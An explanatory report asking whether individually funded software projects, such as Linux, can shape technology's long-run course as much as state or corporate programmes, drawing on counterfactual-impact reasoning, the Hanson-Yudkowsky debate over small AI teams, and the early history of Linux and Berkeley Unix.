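# Can individually funded software projects shape the long-run course of technology as much as state or corporate programmes?

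## What the question asks

An individually funded software project is one whose early work is supported by private individuals, who may be a founder living on savings, volunteers working in the evenings, a handful of donors or a few early investors. Some people think such a project can change the long-run course of technology as much as a government or a large company can, and cite widely used programs that one or two people started. Sceptics reply that those people relied on government-funded research, and that companies took over maintenance once the software became important. The answer matters to anyone deciding where to put money or working time, especially where failure could cause serious harm, as in the security of shared software or AI safety research.

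### Who pays

A state programme is research or development that a government pays for, whether officials direct the work or only hand out grants. A corporate programme is research or development that an established company pays for from its revenue or from large-scale outside investment. The border between corporate and individual money is therefore partly a matter of scale, and exactly where to draw it is a judgement call. A start-up funded by three early investors counts as individually funded, but no longer does once it has raised several hundred million dollars.

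Official statistics use different categories. The *Frascati Manual 2015*, the OECD's international handbook for counting research spending, has four sectors: business enterprise, government, higher education and private non-profit. The private non-profit sector covers non-profit bodies that fit nowhere else, as well as households and private individuals. It would include a programmer who writes free software after work, if statisticians counted the work at all. Business enterprise would include a self-employed programmer who runs what amounts to a business, and a non-profit body that mainly serves companies. The rule on non-profit bodies matters for software because companies often support a shared program through a foundation. National accounts thus have no line for individually funded software, so the comparison can't be settled by looking up totals for individual, state and corporate funding.

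The OECD also counts who performs research separately from who funds it. Funders tend to influence research that others perform, and the OECD notes that deciding the amount and allocation of funding can be a means of control. A firm may therefore influence even a formally independent project if it pays the salaries of everyone who understands the code.

Projects also move between categories. Linus Torvalds began Linux, the core of an operating system, as a student in 1991. It adopted networking methods that had come out of US defence research, and paid staff, mostly from companies, now do most of the work on it. For the February 2026 release, *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports 227 employers and attributes only 3.9% of the changes to developers without one, with another 9.8% that Corbet could not place. The question of who funded Linux therefore has three parts: who started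 it, who paid for what it was built on, and who sustains it now. This report uses "absorption" to mean the move of a project, or of its main developers, into a company or a body that companies pay for.

### Four ways to shape a technology

"Changing the course of technology" covers at least four activities, which the history of electric light illustrates. People can invent something, as Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States did when each produced a working incandescent lamp at the end of the 1870s. They can set a standard that others must follow. Many bulbs still use Edison's screw fitting, and a bulb with a different thread will not fit the sockets people already have. People can also make a technology cheap and widespread, which for electric light took power stations, cables and factories. Finally, somebody has to keep it working, which for a power grid means having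 repair crews on call at all times.

In software, an invention may be a new method or a new kind of program. A standard may be a file format or a protocol (the agreed rules by which programs exchange messages), and once enough programs use it, new ones have to use it too. Spreading a program costs far less than spreading a lamp because a copy costs almost nothing, but someone still has to make the program easy to install and explain it to users. Maintenance means fixing faults, closing security holes and adapting the program to new machines for as long as anyone depends on it.

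Popular histories of technology concentrate on invention. In *Hail the maintainers*, a 2016 essay, Russell and Vinsel objected that innovation is only a small piece of what happens with technology, and in *Make Maintainers* they describe a view of technology in society with maintenance at the centre. Places Journal's *Maintenance and Care* recounts how the research network they founded poked fun at a bestselling book on the geniuses of the digital revolution with a tagline that credited "bureaucrats, standards engineers, and introverts" instead. Russell and Vinsel are arguing about where historians should look, not measuring how much maintenance is worth against invention, but their argument affects which comparisons are fair. Comparing a lone programmer's invention with a company's twenty years of upkeep tells us little about which source of money matters more. The useful comparison is between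 two inventions, or two standards, that different people paid for.

### What would have happened otherwise

A project changed the course of technology if that course would have been different without it. The project's counterfactual impact is V₁ − V₀, where V₁ is the value of the world with the project and V₀ is the value of the same world without it. Nobody ever observes V₀. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) describe examining what would have happened under different circumstances as the core idea that causal statistics shares with research on explaining AI decisions.

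A project's counterfactual impact can even be negative. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages the patient's spine. The bystander visibly saved a life, but the paramedics would have done so without the damage, so the counterfactual impact was a spinal injury. 80,000 Hours adds that a new project carries a similar risk, since it may keep someone else from setting up a better version.

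More often, if one project had not happened, somebody else would have done the same thing a little later. If either Swan or Edison had not worked on the electric lamp, it would still have arrived at about the same time. If a program gives its users a benefit worth b each year, and an equally good substitute would have appeared T years later, the program's impact is roughly b × T, however long people go on using it. With a benefit of $10 million a year and a substitute two years later, the impact is $20 million. Crediting the program with all thirty years of its use would overstate the impact as $300 million.

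Changing the *long-run* course of technology is harder still. Making a technology arrive earlier changes little later on unless the head start has lasting effects. A project changes the course permanently if nobody would ever have made a substitute, or if the substitute would have differed in a way that everyone afterwards had to work with. Edison's screw thread is a better candidate for this kind of change than his lamp. Large effects are also less likely in crowded fields because, as 80,000 Hours argues, someone else would probably have done the work soon afterwards.

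The best way to find out what a project changed is to use a comparison group. 80,000 Hours cites Scared Straight, an American programme meant to keep children out of crime. Crime fell among the participants, and the programme looked successful until researchers found that crime had fallen faster among children who had not taken part. A software program that half the world uses has no comparison group, because there is only one history of computing. *Counterfactual reasoning*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation), acknowledges that substantial uncertainty often remains even after the event.

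Another essay on that forum, *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, describes a further puzzle about shared work. Four parties together produce a benefit x, and each of them is necessary. Because the whole benefit would disappear without any one of them, each has a counterfactual impact of x. Those impacts add up to 4x, though the four together produced only x. The individual figures are consistent, but they should not be added. If a program needed its founder, the public research behind it and the company staff who later maintained it, then it is true of each that there would have been no benefit without their contribution.

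Conversely, if either of two programmers would have written the same tool, removing one changes nothing, so each has zero counterfactual impact on a benefit they plainly produced between them. Counterfactual impact is the right measure for someone deciding whether to act but a bad way to divide credit afterwards, and many disputes about who "really" built a technology confuse these two questions.

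### Some project, or this one

People who argue for small projects often conflate the claim that some small projects now under way will matter greatly with the claim that a particular project, or a particular donor's money, will. Evidence for the first claim gives only weak support to the second.

As a hypothetical example, if 5,000 small projects each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the course of technology, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Any particular project would still have only a 0.1% chance. It may be worth backing if success would be valuable enough, but its backers should expect it to fail.

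Returns to real innovations are similarly lopsided. In the samples that Scherer and Harhoff examined in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), the top 10% of members captured between 48% and 93% of total returns. They concluded that nobody should condemn a technology programme for having many failures, and that a funder must often support many projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success. Even then, they argue, a lot depends on luck because a few extreme results have such a large effect on the total. A donor who can afford three projects is therefore in a much weaker position than a ministry that can afford three thousand.

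A related mistake is to judge a small project's chance of becoming important by looking only at successes. Suppose that nine of the ten most important programs ever written each began with one person. We could conclude that the most important software usually starts small, but to estimate a small project's chance of becoming important, we would also need to count the projects that went nowhere.

A donor's influence also depends on what the money added. The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank, asks how much new good large grants to nonprofits create and how much they merely shift from one capable organisation to another. The same question applies to gifts to software. A donor may fund a project that proves important and irreplaceable, yet change very little if another donor was ready to fund it.

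### Open source, training compute and frontier models

Source code is the text that programmers read and write, which a computer translates into a form it can run. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) requires, among other things, that the licence let people sell the program or give it away as part of a larger package without paying a royalty. Software can be open source no matter who paid for the work. Both volunteers and salaried engineers at large companies can write it, so "open source" and "individually funded" are different categories that overlap.

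AI models fit the term awkwardly. Most of what a model can do comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts as the model works through examples. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a model "open-weight" when anyone can download its weights, and they point out that only some such models are open source. A developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and code private.

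Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) used to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A small model with one billion weights and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Dividing that number by a chip's speed gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying by the price per chip-hour gives the bill, so training compute largely determines what it costs to train a model.

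The word "compute" on its own has a wider sense. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses it for specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Training any one model takes only part of an AI company's compute. Companies also use it to serve customers, run experiments in search of better methods and do safety research.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition: some authors define the term by dangerous capabilities, governments may set a threshold of training compute above which legal duties apply, and some people dismiss the term as hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, without a fixed threshold, and allows the boundary to move as the technology does. Under this relative definition, a small team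 that matches the best model of three years ago has not built a frontier model, although the same model would have been one then.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

There are six kinds of evidence on small projects, and most of the disagreement starts when someone uses one kind to support a claim that needs another.

Working out what follows from assumptions, for instance about how costs rise with the size of an organisation, can identify the conditions under which a few people could outdo a large programme. Deduction alone cannot establish how often those conditions hold in practice.

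Case histories are the best source on who paid at each stage, and one sound case is enough to refute the claim that small projects never matter. But they are close to useless for estimating how likely a small project is to matter, because historians write about software that succeeded and abandoned projects leave few records. Even in a well-documented case, it is a matter of judgement whether anyone else would have done the same.

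Economists can study thousands of projects at once. If grants go only to applicants above a cut-off score, economists can compare those just above it with those just below, which is about as close as anyone gets to observing V₀. But free software has no price, so they must infer its value, for example from the cost of rewriting it. A program's current value also differs from the impact of the person who started it.

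Citation studies, which trace how later papers refer to earlier ones, have the largest samples. But they sort papers by team size, so they count three people in a government laboratory as a small team even though their work is part of a state programme. Much influential software never appears in a paper. Citations also miss some of the most successful ideas, because authors stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted.

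Cost data show how much money it takes to enter a field, such as the training of frontier models, and so indicate what an individual funder cannot afford. Published estimates tend to cover the final training run, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls "only the visible tip", so they probably understate the full cost. Cost data do not show what somebody might discover with a cheap experiment.

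Reports on recent small AI projects are the only evidence about what a few people can do with the tools of the 2020s. The team or its funder often writes the report, and failed projects are seldom written up. A few years is also too short to judge a long-run effect. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" when they must act on a new technology before there is strong evidence about it. Donors to small AI projects are in much the same position.

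## The theoretical argument: when a few people could outdo a large programme

The theoretical case for small projects begins with how little capital software needs. A car maker has to build a factory before it can sell a car, whereas a programmer needs only a computer and something to live on. Most of the cost of a new program is people's time, which volunteers can give and a founder can pay for out of savings. This doesn't hold for software that takes expensive machines to develop, such as frontier AI models.

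Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a team of three can supply ten million users, and a better program can displace a worse one however small its team. This is less true of AI services, which use computing power to answer every question. A large company can also copy a small team's work, putting two hundred engineers on its own version once the team publishes its code or merely shows that something can be done.

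Cheap computers and free copying make it possible for a few people to compete with a large programme, but they don't give those people an advantage, because a ministry's programmers have them too. To explain how a small team could win, the argument must also claim that the obstacle is something nobody has thought of yet, and that extra staff and money do little to make anyone think of it. A manager can divide the work of building a bridge among five hundred people because engineers already know what the parts of a bridge are, but nobody can divide up a job whose parts are unknown. The team with the right insight then wins, even if it has only two members. But those two people could also work inside a large company, which is free to hire insightful people and leave them alone. So the argument also has to explain why large organisations are bad at doing that.

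### The Plan to Singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999, revised until 2001) applied this kind of reasoning to one of the most ambitious projects anyone could propose, the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human, which he called the "Singularity". He planned to reach it through a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using each improvement to make the next. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. These dates were his guess at the deadline for reaching the Singularity before a nanotechnology war that he feared could wipe out humanity, not forecasts of when it would happen.

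In the first version of his plan, small teams play only a modest part. He thought a private effort probably would not be fast enough and that "it'll take an industry". He also thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. A small group would write only the core, an AI architecture called Aicore and a programming language called Flare, and publish it as open source. Outsiders would do most of the rest. He reasoned that a good enough idea attracts more programmers to an open project, whereas each brilliant idea in a closed project makes more work for the same few people. The early product would be a tool that helped programmers find faults and made software cheaper to write. Companies would adopt it to save money, and an industry would grow up around it as one had around Linux.

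Yudkowsky proposed starting with one or two full-time developers, including himself, and expanding to a couple of dozen people once a major donor or a grant appeared. He guessed that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would sustain it for three years. Around $10 million would pay for proper development teams, and $100 million to $1 billion should be enough to finish the project. He warned that even the orders of magnitude might be wrong.

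He thought two programmers were unlikely to succeed by themselves, and he had even less faith in a volunteer project with little money. He also mocked what he called the hero theory of software development. The two programmers were meant to make the next round of funding possible. He thought a couple of dozen people could probably succeed given unlimited time, so the larger sums were mainly a way to speed up the work.

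Yudkowsky looked to wealthy individuals and private foundations for funding because venture capital did not suit the plan. An investor would probably insist on keeping the architecture proprietary, and the project would end up with ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. Building a company first would also take too long.

After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that withdrew much of this. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not plan to develop its software in the open, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He kept the older strategy as a fallback. He explained that he now understood the theory of seed AI better, which might allow a team to build one with fewer resources. He had wanted an industry because he expected a vast amount of programming,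 but a small team looked sufficient once he believed he had worked out more of the central idea on paper. Outsiders could not check that belief, which is a general weakness of arguments that depend on a missing idea.

Both target dates passed without a seed AI. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a wiki entry that still uses the Institute's original name, lists it among several organisations pursuing the goal and records no existing seed AI. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is now better known for research on AI safety. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIRI declined to forecast when advanced AI would arrive and described itself as too small to do all the safety research it thought necessary. It kept the central premise, still suspecting that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight.

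The missed deadlines are weaker evidence against small teams than they look, because no government or company built a seed AI by 2010 either. They do count against confidence that the missing idea was close to being found. The version of the plan that Yudkowsky dropped also looks better in hindsight than its replacement, because AI did develop through an industry, although that industry did not grow out of a non-profit's open-source core.

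### Government projects, and what a few million dollars would buy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects exchanges in which Yudkowsky defended the small-team view to the economist Robin Hanson. At a live debate in 2011, he described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team acquires some deep new insight, combines it with other scientists' published work, works in private for a while and produces an AI that can reprogram itself. He estimated that about ten insights were still missing, definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. He based this estimate on looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging how much researchers already understood, and he admitted that the argument was intuitive and hard to quantify.

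When an audience member asked about secret government research, Yudkowsky replied that what happens when governments try to develop AI is "nothing", though he allowed that this might change over the next few decades. He compared the problem with building a star, which everyone knows is hard because someone would have to gather an enormous amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind feels enormous because nobody knows how to do it, but he said it might turn out to be fairly easy once it stopped being confusing. More staff and more computers would not remove the confusion. He thought it might help to find very bright researchers and let them work on the problem itself, instead of on something that would yield a progress report in two years and justify whoever had approved the grant. He added that many of the most senior people in AI had become senior by failing to build it for the longest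 time, though he conceded that there were exceptions.

This complaint is more about how governments manage research than about their money. In the transcript quoted in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 blog post, he ends by saying that when governments fund long-term research, it works. (In the book, Hanson interrupts before the end of the sentence.) A ministry that gave bright people long grants without deadlines would meet all his conditions while still running a state programme. Private donors can also demand progress reports.

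Ben Goertzel, who works on the open-source AI project OpenCog, estimated in his undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc* that with a few million dollars he could lead a small OpenCog team to a working prototype of an "AGI robot toddler" within three to five years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at roughly human level.) He thought a sort of Manhattan Project with hundreds of millions of dollars might reach the level of a human adult in the same time, if its managers ran it very effectively. Without large new funding, he expected human-level AI between 2020 and 2035.

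Goertzel's few million would pay for the toddler, which is meant to impress people enough to make raising much more money easy, and not for the finished technology. Yudkowsky's original plan was similar, with a couple of programmers at the start and a far larger budget near the end. So even two of the people most hopeful about small AI teams expected them only to demonstrate an idea, and expected somebody with more money to pay for the rest, at least until Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2000. If a small team only has to demonstrate an idea, the argument requires only that the demonstration be cheap. It fails when nobody can see the idea's worth until someone has already spent the larger sum.

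### One missing idea or thousands of small ones

Hanson's objection is about what innovations consist of. In November 2008 he asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve one another. The firm keeps its best improvements to itself, uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

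The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who in 1962 published a plan for using computers to make people better at complex work, including the work of improving computers. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart saw the importance of computers early, had detailed and largely correct ideas about what to build, and led a skilled team for years. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. His ideas had a large and lasting influence, but the tools never made his own group radically more productive, even at making tools.

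Hanson doubted that a few extra insights, or even a trip forward in time to see modern software, would have rescued Engelbart's project. He argued that a tool needs thousands of small improvements before it works well, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. This is the most direct challenge to the idea premise, because a small team has no special advantage if what it lacks is many small improvements. Still, by the distinctions drawn earlier, Engelbart succeeded at invention and left others to spread his inventions, so the case does not show that he changed little. It is also evidence about small teams rather than individual funding, since Engelbart worked at a research institute, largely on government contracts.

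Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the process that produced them, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking would use each gain to make the next. That answer applies only to self-improving AI. Hanson's point about accumulated detail still holds for somebody writing a web browser or a database.

In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether a mind's power comes from its design or from what it knows. Hanson compared a mind to New York. Few people would move to a much better-planned city in the desert, because a city's value lies mostly in its people and the specific things they do. He cited Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It had an elegant design, but it gradually stopped making progress, and Lenat concluded that it did not know enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that Lenat had then spent many years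 putting knowledge into a successor, Cyc, which had not taken off either. He also cited chimpanzees as a sign that a small difference in design can matter enormously, because their brains have almost the same areas as human brains but they do no science.

Hanson gave the basement scenario a small chance and was happy for a few people to work on it. He had also listed conditions under which one competitor would pull far ahead of the rest. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, which he called "lumpy design", and shrinks when competitors share standards or information leaks between them. Open-source software has open code and many shared standards, so on Hanson's account a small team working on it is unlikely to leave everyone else behind, though its ideas may well spread.

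### Lone genius bias

*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* finds it hard to see why Yudkowsky thought an organisation like MIRI might beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. It suggests that part of the explanation is a general human tendency to credit lone geniuses with progress that many people made. Some people credit Einstein with inventing the atomic bomb, for example, though he supplied an early piece of theory and the bomb then took decades of further physics and a project of more than 100,000 people. Edison similarly gets credit for work that depended on a large staff at his Menlo Park laboratory, which on one view was his main innovation. The post speculates that the bias made sense among hunter-gatherers, for whom a major achievement often was one person's work.

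The post also describes a real change over the past century. Nobel committees increasingly divide their science prizes among several winners, and the limit of three excludes most of the people behind a discovery such as the Higgs boson. But people can believe something because of a bias and still be right. The growth of large teams also does not prove that their size caused their discoveries, a question that the citation studies discussed later address.

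Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, largely agreed in the comments. He doubted that the most likely good outcome involved MIRI building most of a safe AI. He also gave a better argument for large organisations than the one about bias: he suspected that the easiest path to human-level AI was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem" and assemble a clumsy system that worked. Evolution had produced intelligence that way, without any philosophical insight. A missing idea therefore holds up a large programme only if the programme cannot spend its way around it. Muehlhauser still saw some hope for a small group, because he thought an elegant solution needed rare mathematical and philosophical talent that large organisations were not looking for.

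The disagreement about how much the number of scientists matters was narrower than the post's title suggests. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) claims that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. He reasoned that the world employed vastly more of them in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970 and did not seem to change any faster. The post accepts that doubling the researchers on a problem rarely halves the time, but holds that the scaling is less bad than Yudkowsky claimed and that problems have become harder. If problems are getting harder, extra scientists may be doing a great deal of good just by keeping progress steady.

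### Illustration: a thousandth of the budget

Suppose a project's output is Y = k × Bᵃ, where B is its budget, k is how productive its people are, and a measures how fast output grows with money. Doubling the budget doubles output if a = 1 and has no effect if a = 0. If a small project has a thousandth of a large programme's budget and equally productive people, it produces (1/1000)ᵃ as much as the large programme.

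| Value of a | Small project's output, as a share of the large programme's | How much more productive its people must be to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | about 3% | 32 times |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 times |

These values of a are hypothetical. At 0.1, a small team only has to be twice as good as its large rival, and plenty of teams might be. At 0.5, it has to be 32 times as good, which probably takes an insight the rival lacks. Poor returns to money narrow the gap, but at any positive value of a the small project still needs an advantage in ability, luck or management to come out ahead.

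The formula holds only if money works the same way at every scale, but many projects have a minimum cost. If an experiment takes $10 million of computing, a team with $1 million gets no result, whatever the value of a. The formula also counts half the output as useful. That may be right for a web browser with half the features, but an incomplete proof doesn't establish its theorem.

The value of *a* is also likely to change over a project's life. It may be low while people are searching for an idea, and much higher once the work consists of testing on a thousand kinds of machine, translating manuals and fixing faults, because a manager can divide that work among many people. If so, small projects should do best at invention and worst at maintenance.

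### Inventing it and handling it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a different objection in part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), "The Project": "no startup can handle superintelligence", meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He expected some form of US government project by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site and a computing cluster costing about a trillion dollars.

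His reasons concern security, accountability and safety, and have little to do with who has the best ideas. He credits AI companies with turning an academic science project into a commercial technology "in a way only a startup can". But he argues that a private company probably cannot protect its models against a determined foreign intelligence service, and that whoever stole a model would in effect have a copy of the superintelligence. He does not want a chief executive or a non-profit board to hold what he regards as military power without the checks that bind a government. Commercial competition might also push companies to rush through the most dangerous period, when somebody may need to delay a training run on ambiguous evidence.

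The start-ups Aschenbrenner has in mind are already far too large to count as individually funded, so his argument applies even more strongly to a project funded by donations. But it concerns control of a finished technology, and a small project could still have supplied the decisive idea. He opens with a quotation about how hundreds of power plants and thousands of bombs began with a few people at laboratory benches. He also recounts how slowly the American government first acted. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 from the early uranium committee, and the physicist Leo Szilard blamed official sluggishness for at least a year's delay.

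The argument would fail if superintelligence were not a decisive military technology, or if private companies could match a government's security. It also assumes that what needs guarding is large and expensive. If anyone could build a superintelligence on cheap equipment once they knew the central idea, a secure site would protect very little.

### An undiscovered kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects something close to that. In 2025 he restated the basement argument for a world where large companies already dominated AI. He believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much they are scaled up or refined, and that a different kind of AI will. He thinks there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm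 repeated across about 100 million units. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, and that one design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.

Byrnes guesses that once researchers understand this algorithm, they could train a human-level AI from scratch on roughly a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that language models needed in 2022. He also guesses that going from a first clearly relevant result to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. Thirty person-years is ten people working for three years, which a few donors could easily fund. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system. This alarms him because it would leave regulators with almost nothing to regulate, and he hopes the people looking for the algorithm keep failing.

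If those numbers are right, nearly every premise of the small-team argument holds. But all of them depend on an algorithm nobody has found after decades of work and billions of dollars. Byrnes says he is working out what follows from his belief about the limits of language models, not defending it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier are rare in highly profitable technologies. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

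Commenters questioned the step from the general claim to the small group. One accepted that today's methods are far from the limits of efficiency, but said that only intuition supported the further claim that a small, little-noticed group would get there suddenly. Another said that neuroscience is an old field and saw no reason to expect anyone to discover its central secret within five or ten years. A third pointed out that several rival designs perform about as well as the transformer, the standard design for language models, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that those designs may have the same performance limit because they all belong to the same general approach.

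A commenter raised a more concrete objection to Byrnes's gaming card estimate. The brain has an estimated 100 trillion connections. If each one corresponds very roughly to one weight in an artificial network, and each weight takes one byte, just storing them takes 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. The commenter admitted that this comparison may be wrong, but Byrnes's estimate can be right only if the comparison is wrong by a wide margin.

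One commenter's estimates somewhat strengthen the case for small teams, even if Byrnes is wrong about the hardware. The commenter estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that this much computing costs about $200,000, falling to perhaps $30,000 in five years. More people can therefore afford to try an unusual idea at a serious scale. The commenter thought such considerations alone justified at most about a 25% chance of a new approach succeeding within ten years.

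### Illustration: a thousand independent projects

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes civilisation as "flipping through the deck" of AI projects, as many groups keep trying, until it turns up a fast one. Suppose 1,000 projects each have an independent 0.2% chance of success. As in the earlier example of 5,000 projects, at least one success is likely (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%), but each donor's chance is still 0.2%.

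A thousand projects would cost $300 million at the $300,000 that Yudkowsky wanted for three years of work. The 86% therefore depends on a budget that a government or a large company could also raise and spend on a thousand small teams. Small projects beat large ones here only if a thousand separate donors would choose more varied ideas than one committee.

Variety matters because the calculation assumes that each project succeeds or fails independently. Suppose all 1,000 projects rely on the same theory, which has a 20% chance of being right, and that each project has a 1% chance of success if the theory is right and none if it is wrong. Each project's overall chance is still 0.2%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 86% to about 20%. Programmers who read the same papers and apply to the same few donors may be closer to this second case. If every project is too small to succeed,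 the chance is zero however many there are.

A donor who cares about counterfactual impact should also consider the chance that their project succeeds and all the others fail. With 1,000 independent projects, each with a 0.2% chance of success, that chance is 0.2% × 0.998⁹⁹⁹, or about one in 3,700. When a donor's project succeeds, somebody else's would usually have succeeded too, though perhaps some years later.

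## Case histories of software begun by individuals and small companies

How soon somebody else would have succeeded differs from project to project, so estimating it takes history as well as arithmetic. For each project below, it helps to know who paid for the first working version, what the developers built on, who else was trying, who pays now, and what would probably have happened without the project. Linux gets the most space because advocates of small projects often cite it and because participants have described its early years in detail.

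### A student's PC

In January 1991 Linus Torvalds, a 21-year-old student at the University of Helsinki, bought the cheapest 32-bit PC he could find. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Linus Torvalds* (2008), he recalled paying about 10,000 Finnish marks, or roughly $2,000, from Christmas money and student stipends. He wanted to explore its Intel processor, so he wrote a small program that switched between two tasks, then turned it into a tool for reading internet newsgroups through the university's computers. He also wanted to download files, which required the tool to write to a disk. By the summer it was becoming an operating system, the program that controls a computer's hardware and lets other programs share it, though he had not set out to write one.

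On 25 August 1991, Linus Torvalds announced the operating system that became Linux in a newsgroup post, *What would you like to see most in minix?* (1991), calling it "just a hobby, won't be big and professional like gnu". The first release followed within weeks. He had written its roughly 10,000 lines alone, in six months of nearly full-time work.

Torvalds could afford those six months because studying cost him almost nothing. Finnish universities charged no tuition, and the state gave students living grants and cheap loans. No official chose to fund an operating system, so Linux counts as individually funded, but Finnish taxpayers helped pay for its programmer's time. Torvalds recalled that his university treated operating systems as a finished subject and that people there found it odd that Linux had come from Helsinki. He would probably not have got a grant for yet another Unix-like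 system, which gives some support to the idea that individuals try things committees turn down.

### What Torvalds built on

Torvalds modelled Linux on Unix, an operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie had developed at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. AT&T had a regulated monopoly on most American telephone service at the time, so Unix came from a corporate programme with an unusually secure income. Torvalds wrote Linux without copying Unix's code. He worked through a textbook's list of the requests that programs can make of Unix, and starred each one when he had written his own version. While writing Linux, he used MINIX, a small teaching system by Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam.

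He also needed a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and he used GCC, from the GNU project. "Without GCC I couldn't have done any of this," he told the Computer History Museum. Richard Stallman had left his job at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 to write GNU, a free replacement for Unix, and his Free Software Foundation got most of its money from donations and from selling tapes and manuals. One of the most important tools behind Linux therefore came from another individually funded project, although Stallman had learned his trade in an MIT laboratory that depended heavily on US defence money.

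Public money did more for Berkeley Unix. *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick, 1999) is a history by one of the system's developers. The University of California at Berkeley got a copy of Unix from Bell Labs in 1974, and graduate students, above all Bill Joy, improved it and sent copies on tape to other universities. DARPA, the US defence research agency, chose Unix as a common system so that its research centres could share software across different makes of computer. It gave Berkeley an 18-month contract in April 1980, then a two-year contract worth almost five times as much. Half of the money from the second contract paid for work on Unix.

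The main result was 4.2BSD, released in 1983. It had a faster file system and supported TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. For a few years, most companies that sold Unix machines shipped Berkeley's version instead of AT&T's. McKusick wrote in 1999 that about half the utilities then packaged with Linux came from Berkeley.

Torvalds also depended on the internet, which in 1991 was still largely a publicly funded network of universities and laboratories. In *The Choice of a GNU Generation* (1993), an interview with the magazine *Meta*, he said that the project would never have got off the ground without the internet. Volunteers, mostly at universities, found faults and sent in corrections over the network. By the time of the interview, only about half of the kernel, the core that Torvalds had started, was his own code or closely related to it.

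### The free rival that arrived late

In June 1991, two months before Torvalds's announcement, Berkeley published nearly all of its system as free software. AT&T had charged for a licence to the parts that came from Bell Labs, so Keith Bostic, a Berkeley programmer, had recruited volunteers over the internet to rewrite Unix's utilities from their published descriptions. Their only reward was being named in the list of contributors. After 18 months they had replaced nearly all the important utilities, and Bostic and two colleagues then removed AT&T's code from the kernel, which left only six files missing. Within six months another programmer, Bill Jolitz, had written replacements for them and had a complete system, 386BSD, running on the same kind of PC that Torvalds owned.

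Torvalds told *Meta* that if 386BSD had been available when he started, Linux would probably never have happened. This is unusually good evidence about a counterfactual, because it comes from the founder and goes against his interest in looking indispensable, but it is still one person's guess about what he would have done.

A lawsuit then held Berkeley's version back. In January 1992 a company called BSDI began selling a $995 product based on the free code. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued BSDI for using its code and trade secrets, and later sued the university too. A judge refused to stop distribution and threw out most of the claims, but the parties did not settle until January 1994, after Novell had bought the subsidiary. The university removed three of 18,000 files, made minor changes to others and added copyright notices to about 70. In June 1994 it released a version that the subsidiary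 had promised not to sue anyone for using.

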